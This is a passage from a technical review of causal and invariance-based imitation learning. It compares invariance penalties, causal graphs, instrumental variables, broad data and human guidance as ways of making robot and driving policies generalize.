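Pooled maximum-entropy IRL overfitted to the recorded paths, even with a standard penalty on large feature weights. The invariance penalty produced a reward that reflected the different paths, and the result improved as the penalty's strength rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Ovinnikov and colleagues judged these results by inspecting maps of the reward. They suggest that the invariant reward would be easier to reuse if obstacles appeared, but they did not test this.

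Some of the improvement could have come from reweighting. The penalized objective averages the log-likelihood within each group and then adds the averages, so a group with one trajectory counts as much as a group with 40. In the hospital example, this reweighting alone would remove the preference for the motorway.

A second gridworld makes it less likely that reweighting explains the whole effect. Its five groups had 50 trajectories each, and pooled training still overfitted. A smoothness penalty, which limits how sharply the reward can change, gave a simpler reward. That reward did not increase towards the goal, whereas the one learned with the invariance penalty did.

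### Retraining robots under altered physics

The larger tests used five simulated robots. For each one, Ovinnikov and colleagues recorded ten trajectories from a pretrained policy, adding random noise to its actions with 30% probability at each step to create variety. They learned a reward, altered the simulator's physics, and trained a new policy from scratch on that reward. The table shows the average true return, followed by its standard deviation, for the tests that perturbed the robots' body masses and used AIRL as the base method.

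| Robot | No regularization | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

The invariance penalty improved the average return on all five robots, but a smoothness penalty did about as well on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The invariance penalty's advantage was clearest on Humanoid, where the smoothness penalty made the reward much worse. The return on Ant remained well below the expert's 3,168.

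Ovinnikov and colleagues also varied joint ranges, motor ranges and friction, and repeated the tests with GAIL and another maximum-entropy method. Of the resulting 60 combinations of robot, physical change and base method, the invariance penalty produced a higher average return than no regularization in 58, and a higher average return than smoothness regularization in 57. It also improved results in LunarLander under changes to gravity, wind and turbulence.

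The comparison with smoothness somewhat favoured the invariance penalty because Ovinnikov and colleagues tried four nonzero strengths for it and two for smoothness, then selected strengths separately for each task. The extra settings gave the invariance penalty more chances of a lucky result, although luck is unlikely to explain such a consistent advantage. A bigger practical problem is that a learner that has to infer the reward cannot use the true return to choose the penalty's strength. They describe the lack of an automatic way to set it as the method's main limitation.

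It is also unclear how much of the improvement is related to the altered physics. Without regularization, Walker2d's return stayed between −4 and 0 whichever physical property changed, and Hopper's stayed between 38 and 149. These uniformly poor results suggest that the unregularized rewards may have been unable to train a new policy even in the original simulator. The results tables do not include a control for this.

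This possibility could explain why the penalty had no significant effect during the original imitation training. The discriminator keeps adjusting to the policy during that training, so it can correct a misleading reward as the policy exploits it. Once the reward is frozen, these corrections stop, and a new policy can keep exploiting the reward's errors. A reward that can train a policy from scratch is useful, but its success under new physics does not prove that the penalty removed a spurious cue.

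The finding also conflicts with earlier work by Ovinnikov and Buhmann, who reported large gains during imitation itself. In their tests, the penalty raised AIRL's average return on Ant from 361 to 2,010. The two papers used different demonstrations and penalty strengths, either of which might explain the difference.

The robot demonstrations are also a weak test of the causal explanation, because they vary only through noise added to one policy's actions, not through differences in experts' preferences. The evidence that the penalty removes experts' habits therefore comes mainly from the gridworlds.

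Szot and colleagues improved rewards without an invariance penalty or group labels. Their method, BC-IRL, repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward, then adjusts the reward so that the policy's actions match the expert's more closely. Because the policy explores while it trains, the reward has to give useful guidance in situations outside the demonstrations. In difficult new settings, BC-IRL achieved more than twice the success rate of the other IRL methods, and its policies generalized more than twice as well as cloned ones. Ovinnikov and colleagues did not include BC-IRL in their comparison, so it is not known whether invariance adds anything to this simpler method.

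### The missing comparison with an invariant policy

No published study appears to compare an invariant policy directly with an invariant reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues compared their rewards only with other learned rewards. Fu and colleagues compared a reward with a copied policy, but that policy came from a single environment and had no invariance penalty. ICIL, the invariant policy method of Bica and colleagues, would be an obvious candidate for a direct comparison.

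The closest available comparison is by Villin and colleagues, who generated small decision problems with 20 states and five actions. The reward stayed the same across problems while the dynamics varied. Each method learned from 100 expert trajectories. Some methods trained on one set of dynamics, and others trained on several from a training set of ten.

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents RIME, one of the multiple-dynamics methods. RIME imitates several experts at once, each adapted to different dynamics. In driving, for example, one expert might drive on dry roads and another on ice. The learner practises in all the training environments and learns a single policy for use everywhere.

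The table shows 100 times the loss of true reward in the worst of 1,000 unseen dynamics, so lower is better. In the evenly diverse training sets, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of dynamics. In the unevenly diverse sets, some pairs were much more alike than others. The ranges cover four ways of choosing which dynamics the expert should demonstrate.

| What the method learned | Evenly diverse training set | Unevenly diverse training set |
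|---|---|---|
| Reward, from several dynamics | 2.86–3.32 | 12.63–19.59 |
| Policy, from several dynamics (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, from one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy, from one set of dynamics (cloning) | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Rewards learned from several dynamics transferred best, but rewards learned from a single one did worse than cloned policies. In the evenly diverse sets, learning from several dynamics mattered much more than learning a reward instead of a policy. In the unevenly diverse sets, RIME did worse than cloning despite learning from more dynamics, perhaps because no single policy could imitate such different experts well. The weakest reward learned from several dynamics was only slightly better than cloning.

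These results support learning rewards when the dynamics change and the demonstrations cover enough variety. The experiments did not test invariance to spurious cues. Villin and colleagues gave every state and action its own label, so the problems contained no misleading scenery or dashboard lights, and neither the reward learning nor the imitation methods used an invariance penalty. Reward learning also had an advantage because a new policy was optimized for each unseen environment, whereas the imitation policies ran unchanged.

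A direct test would train both methods on the same grouped demonstrations, with a planted cue whose relation to the expert's actions varies between groups. Comparing each method with a version trained on the pooled demonstrations would show how much the invariance penalties contribute. The test would then change the cue and the dynamics separately and measure how much practice each method needs in the new environment.

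## Causes that the imitator cannot see

Invariant policies and rewards can depend only on what was recorded. Experts often also react to things that were not recorded, such as a sound or the way a patient looks. An unrecorded variable that influences both what the imitator observes and what the expert does is a *hidden confounder*. ICIL assumes there are none, and Spencer and colleagues' argument that imitation data are not confounded applies only to complete recordings. Researchers who study hidden confounders argue that comparing environments is not enough, because the relation between the recorded features and the action can change between environments even when the expert's rule does not.

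### A horn that the camera does not record

Suppose a driver brakes whenever a pedestrian steps into the road or another car sounds its horn, and at no other time. The camera records pedestrians but not sound. Pedestrians appear in 5% of frames in both of two cities. Horns sound in 5% of frames in the quiet city and 20% in the loud one, independently of pedestrians. The driver then brakes in these shares of frames:

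| Recorded situation | Quiet city | Loud city |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 100% | 100% |
| No pedestrian | 5% | 20% |
| All frames | 9.75% | 24% |

Invariant causal prediction, which searches over subsets of features, finds no invariant subset here. The pedestrian feature alone fails the invariance test because braking when no pedestrian is present is four times as common in the loud city. The empty subset fails because the overall braking rates differ between cities.

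A small change to the example makes the result worse. If pedestrians appear in 20% of frames in the quiet city, the driver brakes in 24% of frames in both cities. The empty subset now passes, while the pedestrian variable still fails. A policy restricted to invariant features would ignore pedestrians and brake at random in 24% of frames, matching the driver about 64% of the time. A policy that braked only for pedestrians would match the driver in 96% of frames in the quiet city and 81% in the loud one, even though the relation between pedestrians and the driver's braking is not invariant.

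### A graphical test of whether imitation is possible

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) shows when an imitator can match an expert who sees more than it does. The main example is a driving policy learned from drone footage of a motorway. Drivers watch the tail light of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show it.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) reduces the example to a single hidden variable. The car in front slows down half the time, and the driver accelerates exactly when it does not, which is always the right choice. A clone learns from the footage only that the driver accelerates half the time, so it accelerates at random and earns half the expert's reward, however much footage it has.

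The test starts from a causal graph that includes the outcome $Y$, even though nobody has recorded it. Deleting the arrows that leave the action $X$ removes the action's own effects, so any connection left between $X$ and $Y$ comes from something else. The graph guarantees that imitation is possible if and only if some set $Z$ of recorded variables blocks all the remaining connections:

$$Y \perp X \mid Z \quad \text{in the graph without the arrows out of } X$$

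The imitator then copies $P(x \mid z)$, the expert's action frequencies given $Z$, and its outcomes have the same distribution as the expert's. The tail light fails this test because it influences both the driver's action and the outcome. If the horn only startles the driver and has no bearing on safety, the pedestrian alone is a sufficient input, but if the horn warns of a danger, no recorded set is enough.

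The test can also exclude a variable that the imitator does see. In an experiment based on motorway recordings, the imitator could use the speed of the car in front and the braking of a car to the left. Weather, which the imitator could not see, affected both the left car's braking and the outcome, so using that braking as an input created a misleading link between action and outcome. A clone that used only the front car's speed reproduced the distribution of the expert's reward with a total difference of 0.0018. Adding the left car's braking raised the difference to 0.2937. Zhang and colleagues supplied the graph themselves, so the experiment supports the theory but does not show that anyone could have found the graph.

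Imitation is sometimes still possible when the test fails. If the action affects the outcome only through a recorded variable, the imitator may be able to match the distribution that variable had under the expert. In a small experiment with images of digits, this approach reduced the difference from 0.1900 to 0.0634.

In a sequence of actions, a later action can make up for an earlier one. Bareinboim and colleagues tested a sequential version of the criterion on four graphs with two actions each, sampling 10,000 random models per graph. In one graph, the imitator received necessary information only after the first action. Choosing inputs with the criterion left an average gap of 0.04% from the expert's performance, compared with 0.26% for a clone that used every recorded variable. In another graph, a clone that used only the recorded parents of each action had a gap of 0.20%, while the other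 two clones had gaps of 0.05%. Invariance methods aim to find those parents, so they may select the wrong inputs when other causes are hidden. However, all the gaps were small, which suggests that ignoring the graph often reduces performance only slightly.

### When the hidden cause becomes more common

The graphical test compares the copy with the expert in the environment that produced the recordings, so it does not cover a move to a city with more horns. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of move for an agent that can observe the hidden variable once it starts acting. In the driving example, this agent is a car that has a microphone but learns from silent recordings.

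Suppose the silent recordings show braking in 20% of frames. The driver may brake when a horn sounds, if horns sound 20% of the time, or only when no horn sounds, if horns sound 80% of the time. These opposite rules produce identical recordings. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such pairs exist whenever the hidden variable does not affect how the state changes and has at least as many values as there are actions. Choosing the wrong rule can produce the worst possible policy.

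The reward determines how much this ambiguity matters. If it does not depend on the hidden variable, a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert did earns the same reward as the expert earned in the recordings, so Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that imitation is feasible. They also show that an agent that receives the true reward while practising can still use the confounded recordings by giving more weight to those that resemble its new environment.

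### Removing noise with earlier history

Some hidden variables are unknown even to the expert. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, allow for both kinds. In their airline example, the experts who set prices know about seasonal demand, which is missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs affect both the recorded profits and the final ticket price, but neither the experts nor the imitator can see them at the time. The recorded action is

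$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's rule, $s_t$ is the recorded state, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert knows, and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is the noise hidden from both.

Cloning goes wrong because the noise is correlated with the state. In a simplified driving example, which is not in the paper, let a car's distance from the lane centre be $s = z + v$, where $z$ is the position it was already heading for and $v$ is a gust of wind. The driver means to steer by $-s$, but the gust also turns the wheel, so the recorded steering is $a = -s + v$. If $z$ and $v$ are independent and equally variable, regressing $a$ on $s$ gives a slope of $-0.5$, so the clone corrects only half as strongly as the driver intended.

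An *instrumental variable* can fix this. It influences the input, is unrelated to the noise, and affects the action only through the input. Here $z$ is such a variable. Over many gusts, a car heading for position $z$ ends up at $z$ on average and receives average steering of $-z$, which gives the correct slope of $-1$.

Shao and colleagues use earlier history as the instrument. They assume that the present noise is independent of the noise $k$ steps ago. With $h_t$ as the history up to now and $\pi_h$ as the closest policy to the expert's that uses only this history, they derive

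$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0$$

Their algorithm, DML-IL, solves this equation in three steps:

1. Train a model that takes the history up to $k$ steps ago and predicts a range of possible continuations up to the present.
2. Draw continuations from this model, so that the policy does not train on the recorded states that share noise with the recorded actions.
3. Train the policy on the drawn histories to match the expert's actions.

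The equation is about averages, so the third step should average the policy's outputs over many continuations before comparing them with the expert's average action. The published pseudocode computes the loss for each continuation separately. Following it literally would again give a slope of $-0.5$ in the wind example.

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots that had to match a changing target speed known only to the expert. Each method learned from 40 trajectories of 500 steps. In ticket pricing, plain cloning did little better than acting at random, and giving it the history did not help. ResiduIL, which uses an instrument but does not account for the expert's private knowledge, did better. DML-IL did best in ticket pricing and on all three robots. However, the robot tests suited DML-IL because the recorded positions were scaled by the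 target speed, so the policy could infer that speed from past movement.

The method also needs a value for $k$. In the next test, the noise lasted 10 steps, but Shao and colleagues gave DML-IL smaller values of $k$. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches the expert without noise.

| Assumed $k$ | HalfCheetah robot | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
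| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Setting $k$ too high keeps the instrument valid but weakens it, because older history predicts the present less well. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did about as well as ResiduIL in ticket pricing.

Removing the noise does not ensure that the policy transfers to other environments. $\pi_h$ averages the expert's rule over the likely values of what only the expert knows, and those values may be more or less common elsewhere. If a driver brakes for unrecorded horns, the learned policy would still brake without a pedestrian 5% of the time when trained in one city and 20% when trained in the other. Shao and colleagues did not test their policies in environments where the expert's private knowledge had a different distribution.

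### Graph-based imitation in long tasks

Tagor and colleagues applied the graphical approach to long robot tasks in which the hidden conditions change after training. In one, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in unrecorded wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The graph excludes the compass from the policy's inputs.

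Choosing inputs for a 2,000-step task took more than four hours with the full graph. Tagor and colleagues reduced this to seconds by analysing a short window and reusing the result at every step. The shortcut is valid if influences die out within the window and the causal structure repeats over time.

They combined the chosen inputs with SQIL and IQ-Learn, two methods that let the policy practise in the environment and learn from the consequences. In the large maze, IQ-Learn without the compass succeeded 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the expert. All four methods that used the compass failed every time. These four had earned about as much reward as the versions without the compass during training, when the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations.

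In the medium maze, the damage depends on how strong the disturbance is. The table gives success rates for three methods, with and without the compass.

| Method | 15% strength | 50% | 85% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning without compass | 80.6% | 81.1% | 81.6% | 77.9% |
| Cloning with compass | 47.7% | 30.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GAIL without compass | 76.6% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 74.1% |
| GAIL with compass | 80.5% | 40.0% | 38.4% | 0% |
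| SQIL without compass | 86.5% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 90.7% |
| SQIL with compass | 80.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the weakest setting, the compass still gave useful information, and GAIL did slightly better with it. At full strength, imitation succeeded only when the compass was excluded and otherwise failed completely. The comparison did not include an invariance method. Demonstrations recorded in several different winds might have revealed the problem with the compass even without a causal graph.

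### Which assumptions can be checked

Supporters of invariance methods can reply that using graphs and instruments also requires assumptions. Tagor and colleagues concede that their method requires a known graph and that a missing arrow can bias the policy. Camera images make this requirement harder to meet because, unlike a compass reading, they don't come as named variables that can be put in a graph.

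Instruments are also hard to verify. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the value of $k$ generally cannot be confirmed from recordings, and that their assumption of additive noise is often unrealistic in healthcare. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, offer a partial check. They fit a policy using a past state as the instrument, then test whether the part of the action the policy doesn't explain is independent of that state. They prove that in linear models with Gaussian noise, every past state passes, valid or not. The test can detect invalid instruments in linear models if some of the noise is non-Gaussian, and in nonlinear models under a further condition.

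Invariance is easier to check in practice than the graphical test, especially for images. With recordings labelled by city, a researcher can measure whether the distribution of actions given the learned features differs between cities, as it does in the horn example. A difference indicates a problem, but either a spurious cue or a hidden cause could be responsible. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because two cities with equally frequent horns would pass and a third could still fail. The graphical test depends on whether the horn affects safety, which recordings without outcomes cannot show. People who know the system have to judge that, so the graphical approach is most credible for machines with a few well-understood sensors.

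## Broad data and human guidance in place of an invariance penalty

Invariance penalties, causal graphs and instruments all depend on causal assumptions that are hard to check. Some researchers would instead give an ordinary learner better data, or ask the demonstrator which parts of the scene matter.

### Models that use every feature

Nastl and Hardt provide some of the strongest evidence for ordinary training. They use 16 tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health, work, education and voting. Each task has several domains, for example regions or types of health insurance. They train models on some of these domains and test them on a new one.

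Nastl and Hardt used published research to sort each task's features by their relation to the outcome. A "causal" feature almost certainly influences the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to influence it. A wider "arguably causal" set adds features whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or runs in both directions. They then trained standard models on each set and on all the features.

One task is to predict whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 a year, with New England as the new domain. Only 4 of the 23 features count as causal: age, sex, race and place of birth. The wider set has 15, including education, occupation and working hours. Accuracy in New England ranged from roughly 60% to 80%, and the models that used every feature were the most accurate.

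Another task is to predict whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis, with racial groups as the domains. Here the causal set has 4 of the 25 features and the wider set has 17. The choice of features hardly affected accuracy in the new domain, where every set, and even a model that always gave the more common answer, came within about a percentage point of 83%.

In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the old and new domains, up to statistical error. Their drop in accuracy between domains was no larger than that of the causal models, and in seven tasks it was significantly smaller.

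The income task shows why the narrow causal set is a weak test. It leaves out a person's occupation and hours, which surely affect earnings, because earnings might also affect them. In seven tasks, models restricted to this set did little more than predict the most common answer. The wider set is a fairer test and gives a milder result. In 15 of the 16 tasks, its performance drop between domains was indistinguishable from the full set's.

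Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM and four related methods, which are designed to find invariance automatically, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of these methods beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. The search for IRM's penalty strength ran from 0.1 to 100,000, so it included strong penalties. However, they selected the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. This favours a light penalty, since a heavy one tends to lower accuracy there, as in the two-town braking example. A user with no data from the new domain has few better ways to choose the settings.

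Invariant causal prediction, which tests subsets of features, ran on six tasks. In four of them no subset passed, as would happen if there were hidden causes like the unrecorded horn. The test may also have been too sensitive, since the income task had more than 120,000 records, enough to detect differences too small to matter. On a fifth task it found no causes. On the last, unemployment, it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether they had worked the previous week, though not having worked is a consequence of unemployment.

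*When Shift Happens* (2025), which attributes failures of this kind to hidden confounding, describes the same pattern in other tabular benchmarks, where plain methods consistently match or beat IRM. This may be because most features in such tables cause the outcome, which leaves little for an invariance method to remove. The paper tested this explanation on generated data with 50 features, varying how many were causes of the outcome and how many were effects. The plain methods still came closer to the best accuracy achieved in the new domains.

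### Whether the causal features were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that Nastl and Hardt did not test causal theory, which predicts that an outcome keeps the same relation to its full set of causes. Machlanski and colleagues examined how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains in three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models. The relation changed most for many of the "causal" features, including race and place of birth in the income task. It hardly changed for many non-causal features, so a model that used them gained reliable information.

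They conclude that either the labels were wrong or important causes were missing from the data. A third possibility is that one cause's relation to the outcome changed because another recorded cause became more common, just as the link between pedestrians and braking changes when there are more horns. Instability in one feature therefore doesn't prove that the whole set was unstable. Both papers agree that Nastl and Hardt's findings do not contradict the theory, only the idea that real tables of this kind meet its assumptions.

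Machlanski and colleagues add a small simulation to show when a causal model wins:

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ is a list of features the paper calls non-causal, and $s$ is 1 in training. The model with every feature does better than the model with only $x$ if $s$ stays at 1 in the test, but worse if $s$ flips to $-1$.

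The equation also determines how often the relation must flip for the causal model to do better on average. Suppose the features in $\mathbf{r}$ are independent of $x$ and of one another, each with variance 1, and let $B = \mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{b}$. With unlimited training data, the full model has an average squared error of 1 without the flip and $1 + 4B$ with it. The causal model, which omits $\mathbf{r}$, has an error of $1 + B$ either way. Dropping $\mathbf{r}$ therefore lowers the average error only if the relation flips in more than a quarter of new environments. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The example is better read as a comparison of stable and unstable features than of causal and non-causal ones, because $\mathbf{r}$ enters the equation for $y$ directly and so is a cause of $y$ in the ordinary sense.

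This reply supports causal theory more than it supports invariance methods. IRM does not require anyone to label the causes. It can keep any feature with a stable relation to the outcome, including the non-causal ones that made the full models perform better. It still showed no advantage in the eight tasks where it was tested.

### Why prediction is an easier case than control

None of these 16 tasks involves acting, so a model's predictions don't affect its later inputs. Predicting someone's income, for example, does not change that person's occupation. An imitation policy's actions do affect its later inputs, and using every feature is bad advice when one of them is the previous action, as in the copycat problem.

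Nastl and Hardt give a medical example where the difference matters. Researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients at low risk of dying, who could safely stay at home. In the hospital data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. Asthma helps predict survival in any hospital with that practice, so a model that used it would score better in a test across such hospitals. But a policy that sent asthmatic patients home based on this prediction would deny them the treatment that the prediction depended on.

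Their results therefore give reason to doubt that spurious correlations usually reverse in new domains. They provide much less evidence about what happens when the learner's own actions disrupt those correlations.

### How merging robot data creates shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* studies policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. Many groups made its sub-datasets independently, using different robots, rooms and tasks. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset. Each sub-dataset is also narrow. Measured by image features, even the most varied one is several orders of magnitude less diverse than ordinary image collections.

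In one demonstration, three policies trained on this collection received the instruction to put a spoon on a towel, but all three picked up a Coke can. The spoon and can tasks came from different sub-datasets, and the policies seem to have responded to the look of the scene rather than the instruction.

The paper explains this with two variables. Let $u$ be something relevant to the task, such as the object to pick up, and $v$ something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset the two are independent, so neither predicts the other. Merging can still link them. If one laboratory films cups from the left and another films bowls from the right, the viewpoint reveals the laboratory, and the laboratory reveals the object. For two sub-datasets of equal size that share no objects and no viewpoints, the strength of the link is

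$$\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

$I(u,v)$ is the mutual information between object and viewpoint, $H$ is entropy, and $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within both sub-datasets, all in bits. If each sub-dataset has one object and one viewpoint, $C = 0$ and the link has its maximum strength of 1. If each has four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints, $C = 8$ and the strength falls to 1/3.

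The formula overstates the effect of variety. The mutual information on the left is exactly 1 bit in both cases, because any viewpoint still identifies the laboratory with certainty. Variety lowers the score by increasing the entropies in the denominator, so the viewpoint no longer determines the exact object. Only overlap between the sub-datasets reduces the mutual information.

Controlled simulations support both parts of the account. The researchers built pairs of sub-datasets in which each range of camera positions went with its own set of object positions, then tested policies with the pairings swapped. They used a small policy without language input, a vision-language-action model trained from scratch, and $\pi_0$, a model pretrained on large robot datasets. When the sub-datasets were narrow and far apart, the success rate was zero. Widening the range of viewpoints or moving the two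 ranges closer together produced some successes in all three models. The policies stopped following the shortcut before they learned to do the task. More varied object positions helped the two models that received instructions but not the small policy, probably because position was its only sign of which object mattered.

Greater variety hurt the second model when each task had a separate viewpoint. Raising the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 cut its success in the swapped test to zero, because the viewpoint became a better indicator of the task. A similar link arose by accident in one sub-dataset of the real collection, where people moved about in the background while the robot worked through its tasks in order, so the background came to indicate the task.

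### Building a bridge between datasets

The paper's real-robot experiment began with the worst case, in which a robot arm learned to handle one object filmed only from viewpoint A and another filmed only from viewpoint B. When asked for the second object with the camera at viewpoint A, the arm tended to go for the first. The researchers tried to fix this either by recording a third object from both viewpoints to link the two datasets, or by using an image-generating model to redraw each recording from the other viewpoint.

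| Training data for $\pi_0$ | Shortcut degree | Success with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate datasets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With each recording redrawn from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The shortcut degree is a human judgement of how far the robot performed the task associated with the viewpoint. Adding the third object also added new demonstrations, so part of its benefit could come from the extra training data. Redrawing the images added no new robot movements, yet success still rose by 35 percentage points. Redrawing may have helped less than the bridge because the generated images are imperfect.

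Adding the third object worked, although it only partly removed the link between object and viewpoint. If every pairing in the data was equally common, the mutual information between the two fell from 1 bit to half a bit. The first object still appeared only from viewpoint A, but viewpoint A no longer determined what to do, so the robot had to use the instruction.

This experiment supports the broad-data view in that changing the data fixed the problem without a change to the training objective. But the original failure occurred with a collection of over a million recordings, and according to the paper, adding more data with the same divisions can make generalization worse. A small amount of data helped because it was chosen to break a particular correlation. To choose it, the researchers had to know that viewpoint was the misleading cue, which is much the same knowledge that an invariance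 method is meant to extract from labelled environments.

An invariance method could not have extracted it with the two original datasets as training environments. The rule "from viewpoint A take the first object, from viewpoint B take the second" is always right in both, so the same predictor is optimal in both and IRM does not penalize it. A classifier loss like ICIL's would discourage the policy from using the viewpoint, because the viewpoint reveals the environment. But it would also discourage the policy from using the instruction, which reveals the environment equally well and which the policy needs. The missing combinations of viewpoint and instruction have to come from new or edited recordings.

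An invariance objective may still help once altered recordings are available. Kim and colleagues' method did much better under visual changes than a matched policy trained on the same altered recordings. But when data from two simulated domains were pooled, a penalty for differences between the features removed nearly all the benefit of the extra data. The paper on shortcut learning did not test any alternative training objective, so its results don't show which objective is better on equal data.

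Large-scale pretraining is not a reliable substitute for either. $\pi_0$ was pretrained on a great deal of robot data and still took the shortcut, though Gerigk and colleagues found that policies differ greatly in how readily they do so. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* notes that the developers of recent models such as $\pi_{0.5}$ and Gemini Robotics have largely stopped using the merged collection. They gather their own data, holding some factors fixed and deliberately varying others.

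### Asking the demonstrator what matters

Sometimes nobody can collect the missing combinations, or nobody has noticed that they are missing. But the demonstrator usually knows what matters for the task. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets people point out the relevant objects while teaching a robot.

Their example is a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where a bowl always stands beside the cup, so reaching for the cup and reaching for the spot beside the bowl produce identical movements. Let $c$ be the cup's position and $b$ the bowl's, each measured from its average. If $b = c$ in every demonstration, the rules "move to $c$", "move to $b$" and "move to $\tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}b$" all fit perfectly. If someone then moves only the bowl by 20 centimetres, the second rule misses the cup by 20 centimetres and the third by 10. More demonstrations in the same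 kitchen would not help, because they would also satisfy $b = c$. When Dai and colleagues tried existing methods on this task, they found that the robot could learn to focus on the bowl and then fail when the bowl was removed.

They also argue that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of input features, which would be another reason to narrow the inputs. But in their own linear model, with $d$ features, $N$ demonstrations and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, estimating the weights adds about $d\sigma^2/N$ to the prediction error, so the number of demonstrations has to grow only in proportion to $d$. Using fewer features still reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but by less than they claim.

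CIVIL collects two kinds of guidance. Before demonstrating, the person sticks small printed markers on important objects, and the robot's camera tracks their positions. While demonstrating, the person can also describe what matters, for example "look at the light on the coffee machine". Training then has two phases:

1. An image model finds the objects that the person marked or mentioned, and the software hides the rest of the picture. One part of the policy's features has to predict the marker positions. The other part learns whatever else in the visible objects helps to predict the person's actions.
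2. A second network learns to produce the same features from the full, unmasked images.

The software also paints the markers out of the recordings, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor descriptions.

In simulation and on a real robot arm, policies trained this way succeeded more often than those from methods that had to infer the relevant features without such guidance, especially in situations absent from the demonstrations. In the coffee task, users attached the markers in less than 15 seconds, and with equal teaching time their robots performed better than robots taught by demonstration alone.

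The second phase may leave a gap. The new network's input includes the bowl again, and in the training images the bowl still reveals where the cup is. The network could in principle learn to infer the cup's position from the bowl, because the markers determine which quantity the policy should use but not which pixels it should come from. A few images with the bowl elsewhere would close the gap, but this means varied data is needed again.

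Human guidance can also prevent a mistake that varying the data without regard to the task can cause. A common way to make policies robust is to change the colours of the training images at random, but Dai and colleagues point out that this confuses a robot whose user wants it to pick objects of a particular colour. Whether colour matters depends on the task, and neither an augmentation scheme nor a comparison between kitchens that all contain red cups can determine this.

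When asked, people may not know, or may not be able to say, what they respond to. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some visual cues are subconscious. Eye tracking does not require people to explain their choices. GABRIL, a 2025 method for games and simulated driving, records where the demonstrator looks and adds a training loss that encourages the policy to concentrate on the same regions. But gaze is a noisier guide than a marker, because people also glance at things that do not affect their decisions and notice others without looking straight at them.

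Other researchers try to find the relevant inputs without the demonstrator's help. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, in which a cloned policy failed after six irrelevant cubes disappeared, adapts the masks of de Haan and colleagues to modern robot policies. Its method intervenes on the policy's inputs to learn which parts of the observation matter.

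## Whether a few environments are enough to find the causes

Invariance methods need training environments that differ in ways that reveal which cues are misleading, though they don't need a demonstrator to point out the right objects. Supporters and critics disagree first about how many environments that takes. The best-known successes, such as Colored MNIST and ICIL's control tasks, used two environments.

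### The guarantee for linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for IRM in a linear setting. The outcome is a weighted sum of hidden causes plus noise. The observation is a linear mixture of those causes with other variables, which may be correlated with the causes and the noise in any way. If the observation has $d$ numbers and the representation keeps $r$ independent features, the theorem asks for more than

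$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

environments. They must also lie in "linear general position", which roughly means that each one adds information the others lack. Splitting one dataset at random into two would not count. A predictor that is invariant across such a set is then invariant across every environment the model allows.

The formula often overstates how many environments IRM needs. In the two-town braking example, with two measurements and one worth keeping, it requires more than three environments, though two were enough. Arjovsky and colleagues ran synthetic experiments in which the observation had 20 numbers, ten of them causes, so the formula requires more than 12 environments. They used three, and IRM still recovered the weights more accurately than pooled training or invariant causal prediction in all eight versions of the problem. They call the theorem pessimistic and leave open which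 problems need only a few environments.

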